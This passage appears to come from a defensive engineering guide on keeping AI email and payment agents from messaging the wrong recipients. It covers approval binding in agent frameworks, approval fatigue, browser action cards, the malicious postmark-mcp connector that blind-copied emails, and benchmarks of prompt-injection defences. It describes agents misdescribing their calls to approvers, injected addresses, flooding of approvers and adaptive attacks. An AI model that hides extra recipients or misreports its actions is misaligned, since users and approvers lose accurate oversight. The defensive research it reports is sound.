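The EU is replacing a set of payment rules that includes this regulation. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

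### What agent frameworks do by default

Many developers add approval with the pause built into an agent framework. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten such frameworks to see whether a paused call could change before it ran. They allowed the approver to edit the call, since that is a legitimate use. A mechanism failed if anyone able to resume or continue the run could change what executed, and passed in part if only someone with write access to the saved data could. They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms.

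| Mechanism | Result | What happens to the call after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | Runs exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The server keeps the arguments |
| Google ADK | Partial | Resists a mismatched confirmation, but not an edit to the session store |
| LangGraph | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
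| Agno | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, approval hook | Fail (low severity) | A later hook can alter what an earlier one approved |

In five of the mechanisms, an approval had no identifier or expiry time of its own, so it worked a second time if someone restored the run to an earlier state. An email would then be sent twice. None of the seven mechanisms that could be tested for flooding limited the number of requests waiting for an answer.

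The audit covers the frameworks' default behavior, and a careful team can add the missing checks. A list of affected versions isn't a safe substitute for testing. An earlier report listed Agno as vulnerable up to version 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced the fault in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested.

A mechanism can pass this audit and still mislead the user. In MCP, the server writes the text of the question the user sees. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went ahead once the user accepted.

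### What the approver sees

Kodathala and colleagues tested a case in which a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent blind-copied another address without mentioning it. They showed the request to 15 current language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card built from the real call.

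This was one of 23 attacks in the test, most of which changed something that the agent's description left out or misstated. The models refused the attacks 30% of the time when shown the description and 98% of the time when shown the card. They also refused 11 harmless requests 16% of the time when shown the card, and never when shown the description. The researchers had filled the message bodies with placeholder text to avoid using real content, and the card displayed it. Of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, 88 gave the placeholder as a reason. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. Operators should still expect a fuller summary to prompt more objections, some of them mistaken.

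The study also used simulated human approvers to test the effects of binding and accurate summaries separately. Changing the arguments after approval or reusing the approval always worked when the approval wasn't tied to a particular call, and never worked with ASU. Binding didn't protect against an agent that misdescribed its request before the approval. In 609 AgentDojo cases where the agent described the user's task while requesting something else, 54% of attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the summary, and 3% when code built it from the call.

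Those figures are for an approver who compares the summary with the task. A simulated approver who believed any agent text on screen did no better with the card, letting through 54% of attacks, because the card also showed the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted. Removing the box cut this to 5%. The language models mostly ignored the box, but it is unknown whether people would, and leaving it out has little downside. Another simulated approver, which sometimes missed small differences, let through 20% of attacks when the screen showed only the payee and amount, as a bank's might, and 6% with the full card.

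Approving messages on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with approving them in a trusted window on the agent's own machine. Nobody tampered with that window in the experiments, so they could not have shown the phone's benefit. The phone would help if an intruder controlled the machine, or if the company later had to prove who had approved a message.

The study had no human subjects, so it can't show how often someone like Ruth would notice the second address. Approval also can't stop a message that the policy allows without it. The remaining 3% of successful attacks were all of this kind. If the accounts assistant may write to any approved contact without asking, it can send Brandt a statement without an approval card appearing.

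### When people stop reading

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 participants who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Although the prompts were accurate and in plain language, participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. The approval rate ranged from 21% for a public post saying the user was travelling to 88% for a phone call to the airport.

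A second group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as sending information or spending money. They saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 in the first group. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 67% of the excess actions they were asked about. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, and some of the excess actions, such as buying travel insurance, may have been welcome, so the rates can't be applied directly to misdirected emails. But they are a reason not to assume that an accurate summary is enough to prevent them.

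Over time, approval becomes a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so a test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence of carelessness. According to the software website Hyrax's report of Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making automatic review the default, and the testers were reviewing commands, which are harder to read than a recipient's address.

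*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. Some had done so to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 reports, the prompt had not told the user what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving more than growing trust. If an application stops asking about a recipient after ten approvals, the user may have approved all ten without reading the prompts.

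An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by making the agent ask for approval repeatedly. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding a moderately attentive approver with requests always worked when nothing limited them. It still worked 45 to 60% of the time when the system allowed only one open request per session and locked the agent out after three refusals.

Asking users for approval less often helps only if the system still asks the important questions. With simulated user fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never asked. The gap between the first two is small and depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, about four in five successful attacks came from actions it allowed without asking.

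Grouping approval requests may work better than dropping them. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, according to Hyrax, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single prompts. Ruth could see the month-end statements in one table of customers, addresses and attachments. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists products that already ask for approval of a whole plan. A plan for sending messages would have to specify the exact recipients, since "send the statements" leaves the model free to choose them later.

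### Approval in a browser

An agent that works through web pages fills in forms and presses buttons, so it has no "to" argument to store. The page may contain hidden fields that neither the agent nor the user sees, and a button marked "Save draft" can submit a payment.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a defence for agents that submit web forms. Just before the agent submits a form, code reads the form's real destination, recipient and amount, including any hidden fields. It shows these details to the user in the browser's own interface, which the page can't alter, and makes refusal the default. It marks the action as high risk if the user's request never mentioned the recipient or amount. After the user approves, the code checks the outgoing request. If the recipient or amount has changed, it stops the request and asks the user again.

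The team tested the design on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Without any confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded overall, with rates from 68% to 100% depending on the model. A confirmation that repeated the button's label lowered the overall rate only to 72%, while the card lowered it to zero. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80% without any confirmation.

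One attack showed an approved payee on the page until the user agreed, then replaced it as the form was submitted. It defeated the label-based confirmation, but the second reading caught it. This was the only scenario of its kind, and Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests of changing pages to later work. Their simulated user also refused every action the card marked as high risk, so the 0% is the result for a user who always heeds the warning. The participants in Yan's study were less strict. Two models accounted for most of the trials, and each of the others had between 7 and 20.

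To protect email, the published procedure would need to record every recipient and compare the full set. It keeps only one recipient per form, and each field that looks like a recipient overwrites the previous one. If a webmail form had both "To" and "Bcc" filled in, one of the two addresses would go unrecorded, and a later change to it would go unnoticed.

### A connector that rewrites the call

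In 2025, postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service, began adding a recipient after the model had written a correct call. It was published on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Koi, a security company, reports that the first 15 versions did only what they should, but version 1.0.16 added a line that blind-copied every email to the developer's own address. The developer had copied the code from a genuine project that Postmark maintains under the same name.

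The model could not have detected this, because it requested an email to one person and received confirmation that the email had been sent. A digest check in the agent's application would also have passed, because the application sent the connector exactly the call the user had approved.

The scale is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumed share in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives 17 September 2025 as the malicious version's release date and 1,643 as the total number of downloads. Koi's report came out on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, so the line had been public for about a week at most. By then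 the developer had deleted the package from npm, but that doesn't remove it from machines where it is already installed.

Pinning the connector's version, as Invariant Labs recommends for tool descriptions, would have kept existing users on 1.0.15, but it would not have helped anyone who first installed the package after 17 September. It is safer to compare the recipient with the approved one a final time after any code that could alter the message has run, at a point the operator controls.

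For the accounts assistant, that point could be a small relay between the connector and the mail service. The relay, not the connector, holds the mail credentials. For each outgoing message, it reads every recipient in the request, or in the envelope if the connector uses SMTP, and compares them with the set Ruth approved. If the connector has added an address, the sets differ and the relay sends nothing. An operator with few tools can do without the connector and have the code that holds the stored call send the message directly.

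The relay works only if the connector cannot send data any other way. A connector that can reach any website could post the text of the statement to the connector author's server without changing the email. The operator should therefore limit the connector's network access to the relay. Comparing the mail provider's delivery log with the approvals each day would reveal any message that had bypassed the relay, but only after it had been sent.

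### Changes that no recorded field shows

An approval can cover only what the code records. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) points out that a token covering the tool, its arguments and its scope does not prevent a substitution that leaves all the recorded fields the same. The paper is about software deployment, but the same problem arises when approving message recipients.

If the accounts assistant uses contact identifiers, the stored call might contain only `marsh_buyer`. If Ruth approves it and a clerk then changes the address in that contact's record, the digest still matches because the identifier is the same. The code should look up the address before showing the summary and store it in the call. At dispatch it should look up the identifier again and stop if the two addresses differ, even if the clerk's change was correct, because Ruth approved the old address.

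A group address such as month-end@example.com can gain a member while its spelling stays the same. If the company runs the group, the code can store the member list with the call and compare it with the current one at dispatch. If someone has joined since, the code should hold the message and show Ruth the new name.

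## Choosing a combination and testing it

Most messages don't need all of these checks. For example, a month-end summary that always goes to the finance team has no recipient to confirm. The table compares the five controls on the three opening questions: whether the destination is permitted, is the one the user meant, and is still the same at dispatch.

| Control | Who can change the destination | New recipients | Question it answers | What still gets through | Upkeep |
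|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-fixed contact | Whoever can edit the contact record | No | Permitted, and unchanged if code adds the address at dispatch | The wrong contact from a menu, or an outdated address | A test message and a regular check of each record |
| Allowlist | The model, among listed addresses, and whoever edits the list | Only people at a listed domain | Permitted | The wrong approved person, a lapsed domain, outsiders in a group | An owner and an expiry date for each entry |
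| Registry | The keeper | Yes, after the keeper verifies them | Whose address it is, which helps to settle whom the user meant | A verified stranger, or the wrong one of two verified people | Verifying, refreshing and revoking entries |
| Provenance rule | The model, and anyone who can write to an accepted source | Yes, from accepted sources | Permitted for this task | A forged document in an accepted source, or a trusted address nobody asked for | Source labels for every tool, and rules for each kind of task |
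| Bound approval | The approver, until the approval | Yes | Unchanged, and meant if the approver reads it | Prompts approved unread, and addresses the approver can't verify | No list to maintain, but someone's attention for each message |

When several controls check the same message, the strictest result should apply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, includes the rule that no later layer may turn a refusal or a request for confirmation into permission. Under this rule, if an allowlist check requires a person to review a message, a later provenance check can't remove that requirement by approving the address.

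Ruth can approve a recipient when she is asked for confirmation, but her approval shouldn't override a refusal. The operator has to decide in advance which failed checks lead to a request for confirmation and which lead to a refusal. It is reasonable to ask her about an unlisted address from a supplier's first invoice, but an address with no source should be refused.

### A procedure for four workflows

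```
1. Can the application supply the recipient itself?
     Yes: remove the recipient field, and go to step 4.
2. Does the agent write only to people the company already knows?
     Yes: use a contact menu or an allowlist, refuse everyone else,
     and go to step 4.
3. Must some addresses come from material the agent reads?
     Yes: list the sources that may supply them, and hold each new
     address until a person has confirmed it.
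4. Would a message to the wrong person cost money or reveal private data?
     Yes: require approval of the exact call, unless the recipient
     comes from the same record as the data.
```

Internal alerts, such as a warning that a payment run has failed, need little beyond a fixed address. Code adds the address, so a hostile email can't redirect the alert. Requiring approval could make the warning arrive too late. The main drawback of a fixed address is that staff change. If alerts go to whoever is on call, code should read the name from the rota at dispatch. A daily test message is also worthwhile because, without one, the team can't tell an alert sent to an abandoned mailbox from a day without problems.

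Customer support replies can go to the verified sender, and code can use that sender to look up the customer's records. Nylas considers unattended sending suitable for order confirmations and routine status replies, but not for anything that commits the company to money, contracts or a legal position. Replies that do can go to a member of staff. This design is inconvenient for a customer who writes from a new address or wants an accountant copied in. Staff could approve every reply instead, but at several hundred a day they would probably stop reading them.

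For supplier payments, the agent's tool should take a supplier identifier and an invoice number, and code should fetch the account number from the supplier's record. A forged invoice can then lead to a payment request but can't change which account receives the money. The payee's bank checks the name, and an employee approves a table of payees and amounts. Changing a supplier's account requires a second employee and a call to a number already on file. This delays payment to a supplier who really has changed banks, and bank name checks produce many false alarms, as the Luxembourg figures showed. The delay usually costs less than trying to recover a transfer.

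An open-ended personal assistant books travel, answers invitations and chases deliveries, so it has to message new recipients every day. If a name matches only one saved contact, the assistant can write to that person without asking. For any other recipient, the operator can combine provenance rules with approval of the exact message, or limit the assistant to drafting. Refusing all new recipients would be safest but would prevent the assistant from doing much of its job.

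### How strict defences fare on open-ended tasks

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AgentDyn*. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and combined them with hostile instructions to make 560 attack cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, and the agent discovers some steps only as it works, for example when a checkout page tells it to log in first. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in the older AgentDojo benchmark require this kind of replanning. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan or by ignoring every instruction in outside text.

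The table gives results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o as the agent. The Kairos figures come from *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), and the others from Li and colleagues.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 10.0% | 1.7% |
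| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | A model sets and updates permissions for each task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Holds doubtful actions and decides later | 51.7% | 1.7% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its program is fully written before the agent has read anything. This limitation would matter much less for an alert agent, whose steps are known in advance.

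The low completion rates partly reflect the test conditions. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without asking. In the Kairos tests, nobody was available to approve a blocked action. The results don't show how a strict defence performs when a user can confirm or approve actions. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacks were fairly weak against the latest models.

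Kairos checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It releases those that a written policy clearly allows and holds doubtful ones, while the agent continues with a stand-in result. A language model then decides whether to release each held action, using what the agent has done since as evidence. This suits email, because an agent rarely needs a reply before its next step. Hempel and colleagues also tried refusing every doubtful action immediately, using AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. Task completion fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. Holding actions also reduced task completion. On AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their completion rate under attack, and those with two or more kept 62%.

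Some recent defences lose less usefulness. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) uses a small model to pick out the parts of each document that the task needs, and adds those parts to what the agent may rely on. With GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks on AgentDyn from 37.8% to 4.4%, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence. However, a relevance test would probably accept Marsh's change-of-address notice, because it is relevant to sending Marsh a statement. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports 75.0% completion and no successful attacks on AgentDyn with a defence tuned only on AgentDojo. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that ActGov's provenance rules lost most of their usefulness when moved from AgentDojo to AgentDyn.

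### Letting the agent only draft

An agent that can only write drafts can't send anything to the wrong person by itself. The user opens the draft in an ordinary mail program, sees the recipients and presses send. Correcting a bad draft takes a moment. This may be enough protection for a personal assistant that handles a dozen messages a day, and it works for recipients who aren't on any list.

Drafting has similar drawbacks to approval. The model still supplies the address, and someone who sends forty drafts a day may stop checking the "to" line. A draft is also less secure than a bound approval if the agent can still edit it. Ruth could read a draft to Marsh, go to find the attachment, and then send the draft after the agent has added a blind-copy recipient. The application should remove the agent's access once Ruth opens the draft, or save any later changes as a new version that she has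 to open before sending. Drafting doesn't work for alerts, and in customer support it keeps a person involved in every reply.

The agent's credentials or its tools should enforce the restriction, because a product's features can change. Claude's Gmail connector could draft messages but not send them until August 2026, when it became able to send, reply and forward, according to Timms (2026) in *How to Connect Gmail to Claude*. Anthropic explains that Claude asks for approval before each of these actions by default, except in Auto mode, and that owners of Team and Enterprise accounts decide whether members can turn approval off. If it is off, a reply can go out without the user seeing it (9to5Google, *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*). An operator who had relied on the connector being unable to send would have needed to check these settings.

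Drafting is also a good way to test an agent before letting it send. Nylas recommends a draft-only run of at least 14 days, and advises against removing human review if the agent would have sent anything wrong in that time. The operator should count messages as well as days, since a quiet two weeks might produce only a few drafts to new recipients.

### An invented month of 1,000 messages

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the accounts assistant tries to send 1,000 messages in a month: 820 to fixed contacts, 150 to people on the allowlist and 30 to new addresses. Ten would go to the wrong place without further checks:

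- Four of the messages to fixed contacts would go to a mailbox whose owner has left.
- Three of the messages to listed people would go to the wrong one of two approved people who share a first name.
- Three of the new addresses are wrong. The model made one up, and two came from hostile emails.

The operator is choosing between three combinations. The first, a closed list, uses fixed contacts and an allowlist and refuses every new address. The second refuses new addresses that have no source, asks Ruth about the others, and ties each approval to the exact message. The third does the same, and also asks Ruth to choose a contact whenever the name in her request fits more than one, which happens 20 times in the month. We assume that Ruth always chooses the right contact but approves one of the two hostile addresses.

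| Combination | Questions to Ruth | Messages refused, by code or by Ruth | Sent to the right person | Sent to the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | 0 | 30 | 963 | 7 |
| Closed list, plus approval of new addresses | 29 | 2 | 990 | 8 |
| As above, plus a question about shared names | 49 | 2 | 993 | 5 |

The closed list blocks three bad messages but also 27 legitimate ones. Approving new addresses lets those 27 through, along with one hostile message. Asking about shared names prevents three errors and adds 20 prompts, the best ratio of errors prevented to prompts added in the table. None of the combinations catches the four outdated addresses, because the contact records are wrong. Regular checks of those records would catch them.

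The ranking would change under attack. Suppose hostile emails produced 40 bad addresses instead of two, and Ruth still approved half. The second combination would send 20 messages to attackers, but the closed list would send none. A company that expects targeted fraud should choose the closed list for statements and invoices, even if it allows new recipients for other messages.

The number of questions also depends on what triggers them. Asking about all 1,000 messages would mean about 45 questions every working day. Asking only about recipients outside the company may not reduce that number much. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports tests of such triggers on 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders. A check for outside recipients necessarily flagged all of them. A narrower check, which flagged a message only if the agent had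 also consulted its memory before sending, still flagged 58 (45%). If all 180 messages to listed and new recipients in the invented month went outside the company, Ruth would get 180 questions with the first check and, at the same rate, about 81 with the second.

### A test plan

The tests should run against a mail server that records messages without delivering them. The tester reads the recipients from the server's record, because the agent's closing summary may be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* pairs each rule with ordinary work that it must not break, and the last column does the same. Without that work, an enforcement point that refused everything would pass every test.

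| Test | What the tester does | Expected outcome | Message that must still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with one name | Asks for the June statement to go to "Alex", with Marsh and Brandt both approved | No message; the application asks which Alex and shows the role of each | The same request with "Alex Marsh", without a question |
| Extra copy recipient | Submits a call to Marsh with a blind copy to `copies@billing.example` | The code refuses the whole message and logs the extra address | A message to Marsh with a copy to Ruth |
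| Expired entry | Sets Marsh's entry to expire yesterday | Refusal, and a notice to the entry's owner | The same message after the owner renews the entry |
| Empty list | Removes every entry from the allowlist | Refusal of every message that depends on the list | The same messages after the tester restores the list |
| Unavailable registry | Cuts the connection to the directory | The code holds the message and logs the outage | The held message, once only, after the connection returns |
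| Altered call after approval | Approves a message to Marsh, then changes the recipient in the stored call | Refusal, and a request for a new approval | The unaltered call, once only |

The first test should also include an impostor, as in the sales-report task that Seip and colleagues used. In that task, the inbox holds two messages signed with a colleague's name, and the newer one comes from the impostor. SA-CUA replied to the right person. A defence modelled on CaMeL sent nothing to the impostor but didn't complete the task. A tester should record that result separately from a correct reply.

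The empty list is the easiest test to overlook. Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, presents a Java framework that checks recorded agent runs whenever developers build a new version of their software. Each test case can list the tools the agent may use. The check fails a call if the list is not empty and the tool is missing from it, so an empty list allows every tool that no separate denylist forbids. Gupta documents this behaviour, and it is convenient for a test case that has no view on which tools the agent uses. The same pattern would be dangerous in a recipient check:

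```
unsafe:  if allowed is not empty and recipient not in allowed: refuse
safe:    if recipient not in allowed: refuse
```

The two versions behave the same way as long as the list has at least one entry. If a failed export from the customer database leaves the list empty one night, the first version lets the agent write to anyone. Ordinary messages still arrive, so nobody has a reason to check.

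*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes a similar fault in Kimi Code CLI, a coding agent. Its settings accepted rules that denied certain tools, but no code loaded those rules at start-up, so the agent checked its calls against an empty set. A tester who read only the settings file would have seen the rules but not that they were never loaded.

AgentTrustCI checks a parameter against a list of permitted values only if the parameter has a value, so catching a missing recipient requires a separate rule. It rejects any forbidden parameter that appears in a call, whatever its value, which is a good way to treat a "bcc" field that an agent should never use. Gupta advises that if the optional language-model judge times out, the case should go to a person for review and never count as a pass. An unavailable registry should be handled the same way.

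AgentTrustCI gave the right verdict on all 55 of its test cases, 30 with faults and 25 without. Gupta wrote the cases for these tests, making each fault visible to one kind of check, and says they don't estimate error rates in real use. The cases replay stored runs without a live model. A recipient check needs tests of this kind, which send fixed calls straight to the enforcement point. These tests take almost no time, so developers can run them after every change. Separate tests with the live agent show how often the model picks the wrong contact.

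Some tests should also run in production. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted environments, runs small probes before the agent starts to confirm that the restrictions are on. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the attempt and set up a fresh environment. A mail application could similarly submit a call to a forbidden address each time it starts, and turn the agent on only if the enforcement point refuses the call.

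### What a clean result means

Suppose a tester gives the live agent 300 varied requests and every message goes to the right person. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If each request independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives 0.99%, and a quick approximation is 3/n. At 95% confidence, the agent might still misdirect up to about ten of every 1,000 messages. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials with no misdirected messages.

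Kaur (2026) calculates the same limits for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model causes harm in 1% of uses, requiring 299 clean trials keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. For very rare harms, no test of practical size is enough. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one request 300 times is much closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones, and 300 requests with full names are weak evidence of how an agent handles requests for "Alex".

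The limit also applies separately to each kind of message. A 14-day draft-only trial in the invented month would cover about 470 messages, and finding no errors would put the overall error rate below about 0.6%. But only about 14 of those messages would go to new addresses, so the error rate for new addresses could still be as high as 19%.

A clean result also provides no evidence about the allowlist if an agent without one would have produced it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent. The tester should therefore rerun the attack tests with the allowlist switched off to check whether the results stay clean.

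The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker looks for cases where the defence fails. In the AutoDojo tests, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini let 28.0% through after a language model rewrote the attacks over six rounds. Rewritten attacks succeeded against Kairos 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful ones exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey, recommends that test reports include the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapts to the defence.

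Rewording a hostile email may change which approved contact the model picks, how a model classifies the source of an address, or whether Ruth believes a notice, so testers should concentrate their adaptive attacks on those judgments. Rewording can't put an address on an allowlist or make two digests match.
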